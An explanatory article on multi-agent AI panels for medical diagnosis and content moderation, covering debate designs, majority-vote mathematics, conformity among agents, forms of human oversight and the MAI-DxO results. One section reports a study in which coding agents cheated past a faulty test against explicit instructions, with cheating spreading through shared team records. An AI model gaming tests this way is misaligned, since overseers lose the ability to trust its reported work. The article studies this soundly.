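# Human oversight of AI panels that debate medical diagnoses and content moderation decisions

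## What is a panel of AI agents, and what does overseeing it mean?

An AI panel is a group of AI agents that exchange views on a case before the group gives a single answer. Each agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, given a role and instructions. The agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds, a procedure researchers usually call multi-agent debate. Since 2023 researchers have tried it on school mathematics, computer code and many other tasks, including medical diagnosis and the moderation of online posts, where a wrong answer can harm someone. Human oversight of a panel means the arrangements that let people check and change its decisions.

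A fifty-year-old man is in intensive care with fluid in his lungs. Eight days earlier, surgeons opened his skull to remove blood after a brain haemorrhage, and they operated again when the bleeding returned. The fluid could be due to heart failure, pneumonia, a reaction to a transfusion, or an injury to the brain.

In the moderation case, a user shares a meme that threatens violence against trans women who use women's bathrooms, with a caption calling the meme violence wrapped in hate speech. A filter that scans for hateful material will find it in the picture, but most people who read the caption will see that the user is condemning the meme.

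### One case, step by step

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the patient's case through a panel whose agents all used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The case came from a published report, so the correct diagnosis was already known. It was neurogenic pulmonary oedema, which means the brain injury had caused the fluid in the lungs.

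A triage agent read the case and chose specialists, including a neurosurgeon, a radiologist and a pulmonologist, from a pool of 43 roles. The system also adds an "independent clinician", which checks the discussion against the patient's first symptoms and the timeline. Another agent drew up three candidate diagnoses. In their first answers, the radiologist and the pulmonologist chose acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a disease of the lungs themselves, while the neurosurgeon and the independent clinician attributed the illness to the brain. The model gave probabilities of 0.935 and 0.615 to the two ARDS answers, and 0.147 and 0.025 to the other two, which were closer to the correct diagnosis, so a rule based only on confidence would have picked the wrong disease.

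In the exchange that followed, each agent read a summary of the discussion and the others' latest diagnoses. This panel adds a test in which an agent rewrites the case with one group of findings removed or changed, and the software measures how much the model's confidence changes: |P(d | C) − P(d′ | C′)|, where d is the diagnosis for the original case C and d′ the diagnosis for the edited case C′. Deleting the pink froth and the crackling breath sounds produced a large gap, 0.434. But both occur with fluid in the lungs, whatever its cause, so the patient's history could separate the candidate diagnoses and these findings could not. In the revision stage, the pulmonologist reinterpreted the lung findings as a consequence of the haemorrhage and changed diagnosis. The radiologist did not, and finished with a confidence of 0.986 in ARDS.

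Aggregation turns such a split into one answer. This system accepts a diagnosis if at least 75 per cent of the specialists agree on it. Otherwise, a judge agent picks one of the original three candidates. In this case the judge picked neurogenic pulmonary oedema, and the system output that diagnosis with a written rationale.

The researchers chose this tidy example as an illustration. The case text included the statement that nothing except the brain injury explained the fluid, which nearly gave the agents the answer. Doctors had also already declared the man brain dead and moved him to intensive care for organ donation, so his treatment did not depend on the result. Agents also can't be relied on to change their minds as the pulmonologist did. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found that the dominant failure in the discussion stage was agents repeating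 their first views.

### Three designs, and two things that resemble them

In the oldest design, the agents are equals. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave copies of one model the same question, pasted each copy's answer into the prompts of the others, and asked for an updated response. One question asked for the number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. The researchers described the agents as rather "agreeable" and found that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. A small change in a prompt's wording can therefore alter what a panel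 decides.

When equal agents fail to agree, the panel needs an aggregation rule to choose its answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares two kinds of rule. Consensus rules require half, two thirds or all of the agents to agree. Under voting rules, each agent casts a single vote, ranks all the answers or spreads up to 25 points among them.

Medical panels more often assign expert roles. In *MedAgents* (2023), the experts vote yes or no on a shared report, and the system rewrites it after each round of objections until everyone approves or the attempts run out. A role can be as simple as the template in *MDAgents* (2024), which consists of a job title, a description and an instruction to collaborate with the other experts. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) further develops the orchestrator, the part of the system that assigns roles and decides what happens next. Its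 orchestrator is an "attending physician" agent that picks three specialists for each patient. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse each candidate diagnosis, or abstains, as an addiction specialist should when the diagnosis is a narrowed artery in the neck. If the specialists with an opinion agree and outnumber the abstainers, their view stands. If abstentions dominate, the attending agent's first judgement stands. If some vote to keep and others to refuse, the attending agent weighs their arguments and may overrule the majority.

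Microsoft's 2025 diagnostic panel also uses physician roles. In content moderation, *MV-Debate* (2025) uses four analysts: one reads the surface content of a post, one looks for hidden meanings, one compares the text with the picture, and one supplies social context.

Giving a model a role changes what it attends to but adds no knowledge. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 designs. In 81.5 per cent of the designs, all the agents in a debate shared one base model, though some of those designs also tried mixed teams. The neurosurgeon and the pulmonologist in the patient's case were the same model with different instructions. Agents that share a model can make the same mistake for the same reason, and such correlated errors are the standing worry about panels.

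The courtroom design makes agents disagree by assigning them opposing roles. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the post with the meme. The prosecutor presumes guilt and is told to be "maximalist, hyper-vigilant, and strict". The defender presumes innocence but must argue from concrete evidence, and the judge reads both sides and rules. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had labelled the post hate speech when working alone. In the panel, the prosecutor argued that the meme equated trans women with predatory men, the defender replied that the user was quoting it to condemn it, and the judge cleared the post.

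That post went through a single exchange because a quick scan had found an open threat. Posts without open hate get a longer trial of up to three rounds, but only if the prosecutor finds something to charge. In one case, the prosecutor did not recognise a meme's use of "dishwasher" as slang for women and found nothing to charge, so the system dismissed the case before the defender or the judge took part.

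People often confuse panels with a cheaper method, asking one model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, drawing up to 40 independent samples per question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains statistically why it works. If a model answers a question correctly more than half the time, the majority answer becomes almost certain to be right as the number of samples grows. Even a model that is right 30 per cent of the time can still get the right result if its wrong answers are spread across many alternatives. But when the model favours one particular wrong answer, more samples make that answer more likely to be chosen. Lu and colleagues object that the variety among samples is noise, not a difference in specialist perspective. The objection is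 reasonable, but their own specialists also vote without reading one another's arguments, and only the attending agent sees them all. Motger and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which agents must be able to oppose each other over several rounds, and by that definition Lu and colleagues' panel is a borderline case.

"Debate" also has an older meaning in AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents state answers, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge. In one example, the agents are asked where the judge should go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge who had forgotten about passports can now decide. The proposal rests on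 the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It uses debate for training, so once the agents have learned to win honestly, the finished system can answer without debating. The panels described above instead debate live cases without a human judge, and their agents have not been trained to expose each other's errors. Evidence that debate helps a human judge is therefore weak evidence for panels that run without one.

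### When the person acts

A judge agent is another language model, often the same one the other agents use, though it is easy to mistake for a supervisor. Lu and colleagues use "escalating" a conflict to mean passing it to the attending agent, whereas in human oversight, escalation passes the case to a person. The forms of human oversight differ mainly in when that person acts.

A person can approve every decision before it takes effect. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical AI into four levels, from tools that explain what an MRI scan is to agents that assemble earlier results, draft an order and queue it for sign-off. Even at the top level, a clinician reviews each action. For the man in intensive care, a physician would read the panel's diagnosis and accept or reject it before anyone treated him.

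Reviewing only selected cases takes less work, but the oversight then depends on how those cases are selected. Lasting dissent, like the radiologist's, could be a signal to send a case to a doctor. There was no such signal for the dishwasher meme because the panel never disagreed about it.

Someone can also monitor the system as a whole by tracking error rates, differences between groups of users, and changes over time. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores from Perspective API, a widely used service for rating how toxic a comment is, shifted enough between evaluation periods to change how models ranked. A reviewer who looks at one post at a time would be unlikely to notice such a shift. Monitoring can show that a panel errs too often, but it doesn't correct the panel's mistake for a particular user or patient.

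In an appeal, a person reviews the decision after it has taken effect, because someone has complained. This works for a user who knows their post was removed, but it works poorly for patients, who may learn of a missed diagnosis only when the illness gets worse. Most real arrangements will mix these forms of oversight, and readers learn little from a claim that a panel operates "under human oversight" unless they are told which forms it uses.

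### Validation, oversight and accountability

Suppose a hospital used the panel and it wrongly settled on ARDS. Validation concerns whether the system was good enough to use on such patients at all, which requires evidence about a stated purpose, a kind of patient and a setting. Oversight concerns who was supposed to check this diagnosis and whether they could have caught the mistake. Accountability concerns who must explain the error to the family, put it right and bear the consequences.

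Discussions of medical AI tend to treat oversight, accuracy and responsibility as one issue, usually with the assurance that a doctor remains in charge. Having a doctor in charge provides oversight only if the doctor has the time and information to disagree. It does not make the panel itself more accurate, and it may shift blame onto the doctor without anyone having decided that it should. *Not Just One Agent* (2026), a review of medical multi-agent systems, calls for traceable evidence, human oversight and prospective clinical validation (tests that enrol patients first and then observe the results). These are separate requirements, and meeting one does not satisfy the others.

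Ye and colleagues base the evidence a system needs on what it is allowed to do. A tool that informs must be shown to be factually accurate, one that recommends must be shown to have well-calibrated confidence, and one that acts under supervision must be shown to use other software safely and leave a usable audit trail. The less a hospital knows about a panel's accuracy, the more it relies on the human reviewer. Experiments with human judges of debates, such as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), have begun to test whether reviewers can be relied on this much.

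### Why compare diagnosis with moderation

AI panels work under very different conditions in medicine and content moderation. A diagnosis is usually correct or incorrect as a matter of fact. The fluid in the man's lungs had a cause, and a panel that named another cause was wrong however well it argued. The correct answer may become known only after a biopsy or a post-mortem, and sometimes the records never contain it. For example, one of the collections on which You and colleagues tested their panel, drawn from emergency departments, lists "diagnoses" such as fever of unspecified cause.

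The people who set the standard for judging posts disagree with each other. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Sun and colleagues report a kappa of 0.15 for one widely used collection of about 150,000 posts with pictures. Their own annotators reached 0.59, which rose to 0.94 after the researchers removed 2,869 of 8,438 posts, most of them because the three annotators did not reach a majority. Removing those posts makes a cleaner test, but a platform still has to decide whether to leave up or take down the posts its moderators disagree about.

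The two fields also differ in volume. A physician can plausibly read every diagnosis a panel proposes for her own patients, but nobody can read every post on a large platform. Kath and colleagues note that even running a large language model on every post is often too slow and too expensive, so platforms reserve such models for the grey areas that smaller classifiers handle badly. A moderation panel would then review only the posts that smaller classifiers passed to it, and human moderators would review even fewer.

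## Does debate between agents make their answers more reliable?

A panel of agents could be more reliable than a single agent for two reasons. First, if agents make different mistakes, a majority vote outweighs many of them. This works only if their errors are largely independent, and language models' errors are far from independent. Second, an agent that reads another's reasoning may notice a faulty step, which a vote alone cannot reveal. This helps only if agents abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones, and whether they hold on to right answers depends on the models and the rules of the debate.

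### The arithmetic of a majority

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, set out the voting argument for juries in 1785. Take five agents that each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and err independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are. For an odd number n of agents with individual accuracy p, the probability of a correct majority is

M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

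where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n. For the five agents, the probabilities that exactly three, four and five are correct are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328. Together they make 0.942, so the panel is right 94.2 per cent of the time.

Now let all five agents share one answer in half of the cases. In those cases the panel is really a single agent, right 80 per cent of the time. If s is the proportion of such cases, the majority is right with probability

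s × p + (1 − s) × M(n, p),

which here is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.942 = 0.871. At 87.1 per cent, the panel has lost half of what voting gained. More agents would recover little of it, since even a thousand of them would stop at 90 per cent.

How far real models depart from independence is something Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured. Nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Kohli calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models coincided, averaged the results into a correlation φ, and converted that into a number of effective votes for k models:

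effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The correlation between agents' errors, φ, is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. In the shared-answer example φ is 0.5, so the five agents are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes. Kohli's nine models had a φ of 0.391 and were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

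The panel of nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, whereas voters with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94 per cent. The panel's best member scored 71.8 per cent alone, and on two other sets of items the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, although less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

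These figures probably overstate the problem for questions with a firm answer. Kohli drew a third of the items from those the annotators disagreed on most, and on these items a model that sides with a large minority of annotators is counted as wrong. The data are therefore a better guide to content moderation than to diagnosis.

Agents make the same errors for several reasons. Those built on one base model inherit its gaps, and different companies train their models on much the same text. In an extreme example from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known link between them, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so using better models doesn't automatically make a panel more reliable. The case information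 can also mislead every agent, as when a referral letter omits a drug the patient takes and nine unrelated models all miss it.

If a panel's answer is chosen from its models' answers, whether by a vote or by a judge, it can be right at most 1 − β of the time, where β is the proportion of questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that correlations between pairs of models understate β by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on mathematics, code and science questions with open answers. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, β was near zero, presumably because at least one of many models will pick the right option by luck. Diagnosing a patient doesn't usually mean choosing from a short list of given answers, so multiple-choice exams probably overstate how much a medical panel can gain from pooling answers.

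### Debate against voting

Most debates end in a vote, so the vote alone may explain why a panel beats a single agent. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate by counting five agents' votes before any of them had read another's answer, and again after two, three and five rounds of debate. The seven tests included arithmetic, school mathematics, common sense, formal logic and a medical exam. With both small open models they tried, the vote without debate had higher average accuracy than any of the nine debate set-ups. Debate lowered accuracy most in arithmetic, where one model's vote was right 99 per cent of the time without debate and 67 per cent after three rounds in which each agent read all the others' answers.

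That vote also took less computation than the debates, since it used only the opening answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debates among three agents over three rounds with a vote on nine independent answers, so that both methods produced the same number of answers. Across 23 open models, the two methods performed almost equally well. But the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because each agent has to reread the others' answers in every round. Nearly all the benefit of debating came from the first exchange.

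| Accuracy, per cent | One agent | Debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, best debate of nine | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, best debate of nine | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models, one model per panel | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 80 panels of three different models | – | 88.4 | 89.4 |

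Earlier work made debate look much better largely because it compared panels with a single agent that had to answer straight away. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five published debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. With GPT-4o-mini, the methods beat a single agent given only the question in 34 of 45 comparisons, much as their inventors had reported. But when the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the single agent's prompt, its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 65.3 to 80.7 per cent, while the debate method of Du and colleagues scored 74.7. No debate method did significantly better than the step-by-step agent in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

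Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why talking adds so little. Picture an agent's opinion as an urn of A balls, each marked with an answer, a share p of them with the correct one. The agent draws a ball to give its answer. It then reads m answers from the others and adds a ball for each. If the others are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected share of correct balls becomes

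(Ap + mp) / (A + m) = p,

exactly what it was before. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Single debates wander towards the truth or away from it, and over many debates the movements cancel.

The theorem assumes that agents only count answers. An agent that could tell a sound argument from a bad one would add balls selectively, and p would rise. The theorem therefore describes a debate in which criticism has no effect, and whether real debates are like that has to be tested. In this experiment they were, as the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. When the researchers froze each agent as soon as it reached the correct answer, the panel's average rose to about 83 per cent. So the agents had much of the knowledge they needed, but a working panel can't use this method because it has no answer key.

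An orchestrator might instead hold a debate only where it is likely to help. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested this with a controller that was given three initial votes. On average, debate beat voting only slightly, with many wins and losses cancelling out. The controller could identify questions on which debate was harmless, but not those on which it helped.

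### How a correct agent gives way

Zhang and colleagues describe a debate that shows how easily an agent's answer can change. Three agents had to name the feeling of a person having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, so the majority now favored "laughter", although no agent had offered a new fact. One agent explained that since another had picked laughter, "I will align with that insight".

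The pressure to change an answer more often comes from the majority. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten different groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared the accuracy of each group's vote before and after two rounds of debate. An agent was most likely to drop a correct answer when no other agent shared it. On common-sense questions, all ten groups got worse. On MMLU, a group of two Llama agents and one weaker Mistral agent fell from 51.8 to 43.6 per cent, even though the stronger agents were in the majority. However, six of the ten groups improved at school mathematics, and the group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on MMLU.

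In these experiments, each agent received the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" along with a request for an updated answer, which comes close to inviting a change. Wynn and colleagues tried a version of the prompt that promised a payoff only for correct answers. It did not significantly reduce the number of correct agents that changed their answers, and in many cases the number went up.

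In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debates among ten copies of a small model with two controls. In one, each agent revised its own answer without seeing any others, because a request to revise might be enough to unsettle it. In the other, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, because a longer prompt might confuse it. On difficult mathematics and science questions, debating agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time, and reading just two other agents' responses was enough to produce strong conformity. In the worst combination of model and test, the final vote was wrong on 32.3 per cent of the problems even though at least one agent had found the correct answer. Revising alone was at least as accurate as debate and used between a third and a half as much computation. The researchers attribute the conformity to training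 on human ratings, which rewards models for agreeing with people and may teach them to agree with each other.

Ferreira and colleagues found a better balance between corrections and new errors in their larger set of models. Agents corrected themselves in 7.6 per cent of cases and abandoned a correct answer in 4.0 per cent. These debates fixed more mistakes than they introduced, but they only tied with voting, because using the same effort to generate new answers fixed just as many.

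What happens when most of the panel starts out with the same wrong idea? Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, worked this out mathematically. They suppose that a model first infers an underlying idea θ, such as "this illness began in the brain", and then answers from it. After an agent has read the case x and the answers z₁ to zₙ, the weight it gives to each idea is proportional to

P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).

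This product includes one factor for the case and another for each answer. In the example of the man with fluid in his lungs after a brain haemorrhage, the notes might favour a brain injury over a lung disease by four to one. If each answer of "lung disease" doubles the odds on lung disease, three such answers shift the odds to two to one in its favour. An agent would be right to reason this way if three colleagues had examined the patient separately, but if the answers come from three copies of one model, the agent has counted one opinion three times.

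Estornell and Liu define a misconception as a model's tendency to attribute more than half of the cases produced by one idea to a different, wrong idea. They prove that the more agents share the misconception, the lower the panel's expected accuracy after the final round. Adding agents is unlikely to help, since other models have probably learned the same mistake from the same data. The proof doesn't show how much accuracy falls. It also assumes that the case and the other agents' answers affect an agent only through the idea it infers from them, which largely excludes agents that reread the notes and catch a misquotation. Three remedies improved debates on four benchmarks: keeping only the answers that differ most from each other, keeping only those most relevant to the question, and having a model find and refute misconceptions.

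Debate can make a panel more unanimous without making it more accurate, so a scheme that sends only disputed cases to a person can miss errors the agents agree on.

Most of these experiments used small or older models, and newer ones may be less easily swayed by other agents. Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, offers mixed evidence on this, from programming rather than debate. Each agent received a problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructions that forbade cheating to get past it. When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Adding an AI reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat helped only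 partly, as 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected code still cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The agents may not have copied purely out of conformity, because the record also showed them a method that worked. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and nobody has yet run an equivalent experiment with diagnoses or posts. But a moderation panel that consults its own accepted decisions reads a very similar record, so one bad decision could spread in the same way.

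### Where debate has helped

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for debate. It argues that most panels give their agents the wrong goal. An agent told to win gains by persuading the judge, whether or not it is right, and an agent told to reach consensus gains by dropping its objections. In the paper's own design, each of two agents tries to supply what the other has missed. They must quote their evidence, and software checks each quotation word for word. They also concede good points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. The agents debate only if they disagree at the start.

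The models had to spot errors in GPT-4's answers and were scored on F2, which penalises both false alarms and missed errors, but misses more heavily. Over ten repetitions, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone and Llama-3.1-70B scored 77.3. Together they scored 83.5 in collaborative debate, 82.1 when they sought consensus and 62.1 when the system assigned them opposite sides. Voting across both models levelled off at about 82 however many answers the researchers added, so collaborative debate beat voting here for the same amount of computation.

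The advantage is small, however, and depends on the partner model. When the researchers paired GPT-4o-mini with a weaker model, the collaborative debate scored 79.4, less than GPT-4o-mini alone. F2 also favours systems that flag errors readily. On a score that weighs false alarms and missed errors equally, the gain over GPT-4o-mini was 1.4 points in a single run. But detecting errors is much closer to a panel's job than school arithmetic is, and the checked quotations give an agent something to consider besides how many other agents disagree with it.

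Assigning agents to argue opposing sides has also worked poorly in other studies. Zhang and colleagues tested a design with an "angel", a "devil" and a judge, and in 36 comparisons it never significantly beat one agent thinking step by step. In the transcripts that Chen and colleagues examined, opponents invented evidence and overstated their certainty. This is a concern for courtroom panels like the one that cleared the meme post. Opposing sides have helped judges in some studies, most clearly when the debaters knew something the judge did not. A panel in which one agent reads the scan and another reads the clinical notes is closer to that condition than a panel of five agents that all read the same text.

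Dissent seems to work better when the dissenter has found something specific. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Timing also mattered. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Mixing base models is the most common proposal for making agents' errors less alike. Zhang and colleagues let each agent in a debate draw at random on GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. These mixed debates averaged 76.7 per cent over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3 for debates using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9 for those using only Llama. They also report an average of 77.0 for GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step without a panel, although they present mixing models as the cure for debate's weaknesses.

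Ferreira and colleagues compared debate among different models with a simple vote among those models. Voting won by about one point across 80 teams, and won again on a second set of problems. Mixing models was still worthwhile. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak and middling models beat their own best member by ten points or more, and these gains were larger with voting than with debate. In debates, mixed teams also overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of one model. The strength of the members mattered more than their variety, with all-strong teams averaging 93.7 per cent and all-weak teams 75.6 per cent. On this evidence, a hospital that can afford three good models should use all three and count their votes, adding debate only if it has a specific reason to.

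Giving one model several personas is a poor substitute. In the same experiments, three nearly identical personas lowered scores on knowledge and school-mathematics tests by 4 to 7 points, and more varied personas lowered them by less. The personas were odd, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, so the result may not apply to personas such as a cardiologist and a radiologist. Choi and colleagues tried a more relevant team on the medical exam, with a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. The debate scored 84.2 per cent against 82.4 for the vote, a difference of five answers on the 272-question exam.

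Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, trained a separate model to decide when a debate should stop. It reads each round and either orders another or ends the debate with a final answer. They rewarded it for stopping once some agent had the right answer and for choosing correctly. With two debaters running on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 67.2 per cent on MMLU, against 62.0 for an untrained judge and 62.6 for one agent thinking step by step. With a different base model, it scored 69.8 on the same test, and one agent with no special prompt scored 69.6. The approach addresses an important problem, since panels often discard correct answers they already have. But two debaters who disagree cannot produce a majority, so beating their vote is weak evidence that the method works, and the main comparison includes no vote over a larger number of independent answers.

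### What a panel should have to beat

A gain over the base model's first answer says almost nothing about debate. That caution applies to Microsoft's diagnostic panel, which did better than its base model, as much as to any other. Anyone who claims that a panel's discussion makes it more reliable should compare it with at least these alternatives, on the same cases:

- the panel's best single model, with room to reason step by step;
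- a vote over independent answers from the same models, in the same proportions and for the same number of tokens;
- the same agents revising their own answers without seeing anyone else's;
- the same panel without its assigned roles.

A panel with a trained moderator has a further rival, which is one agent that has had the same amount of training.

Comparisons can also be unfair to debate. Ferreira and colleagues at first found that debate scored 1.8 points lower than voting. They then noticed that long discussions had filled the models' context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once, and agents were returning empty answers that the software scored as wrong. The gap disappeared with a larger window. A panel in actual use can fail in the same way, and the risk is greatest in the longest discussions, which may well be about the hardest cases.

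## How well do AI panels diagnose?

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is probably the best-known medical panel. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases. Generalist doctors who could look things up scored 36.1 per cent (Antipov, 2026, *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*). But GPT-5, the OpenAI model on which the panel ran, scored 78.9 per cent by itself, so the panel added only 4.3 points of the 47.1-point lead over the doctors.

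### The test

Most tests of medical AI give the model the whole case at once, often with a list of answers to choose from. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the Microsoft study, describes a test in which the diagnostician has to decide what to find out. The test uses 304 consecutive case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. These are teaching cases about real patients, and the journal picks them partly because they are hard.

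Each case opens with two or three sentences. In one, a hospital in Argentina evaluated a 52-year-old man for fever and failing lungs. Scans showed cloudy patches in his lungs, and red cells made up 56.9 per cent of his blood, which is high. The diagnostician, human or machine, can then ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, but can give only one.

A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full record, including the correct diagnosis, and releases a finding only on request. It rejects vague requests, so a diagnostician must order a specific test, such as a blood count, rather than "blood work". It does not interpret results.

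People often asked for tests that the original patient never had. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which hinted that the line of inquiry was wrong. The researchers then had it invent a result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems, but after discussion they concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

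A judge agent running on OpenAI's o3 grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 5 means the published diagnosis or a more specific version of it. A 4 means the right disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong, so that treatment would stay largely the same. A 3 means the right general category with a major error, such as the wrong cause, and a 1 means an answer that would probably lead to harmful care. Only 4 and 5 count as correct. If the man with the brain haemorrhage had been in this test, a panel that recognised the fluid in his lungs but attributed it to a lung problem would have failed.

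The judge, o3, was also the panel's base model in 2025, so it might have graded the panel's diagnoses generously. To check, Microsoft's physicians graded 56 of the panel's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

Nori and colleagues also estimated what each diagnosis would cost. They counted every round of questions as a 300-dollar visit. For tests, they used software to translate each request into American billing codes and look up the price in one large health system's 2023 list. They call the totals "first-order approximations". The totals are good enough for comparing diagnosticians on the same cases, but not for hospital budgeting.

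### Five doctors played by one model

A single model plays all five members of the panel. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between these diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests when they would reveal as much, and can veto expensive ones that would reveal little. Dr. Checklist silently checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After conferring, the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis.

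In DxO, one panel member does most of the diagnosing, while the others choose tests, raise objections, monitor costs and check for errors. Because the five members don't vote on the same question, the mathematics of majority voting has little bearing on DxO. If discussion improves its accuracy, it must be because one member notices what another missed.

Nori and colleagues describe a case where the panel did much better than o3 alone. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated. Alone, o3 focused on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin from inside the hospital in the first round. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis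 at a total cost of $795.

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Science* paper, retells a similar case with GPT-5. The patient had been falling for months, had weak legs, bruised easily, and was losing teeth from bleeding gums. Working alone, GPT-5 ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and settled on an explanation that combined several factors but missed the cause. The panel linked the bleeding gums and tooth loss to a past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

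The researchers credit the ranked list and the challenger for successes like this, since the model alone tended to stick to its first diagnosis. But in the sanitiser case, the decisive idea came in the first round, when the challenger had hardly anything to challenge. The panel's own designers also chose these examples. To judge the discussion by its cases, readers would also need to know how often it led the panel to reject a diagnosis that the model alone got right.

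### The panel against doctors

For the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians typed their questions to the same gatekeeper. On average they took 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions, ordered 7.2 tests and spent an estimated 2,963 dollars. They diagnosed 19.9 per cent of cases correctly, and the best physician diagnosed 41 per cent correctly.

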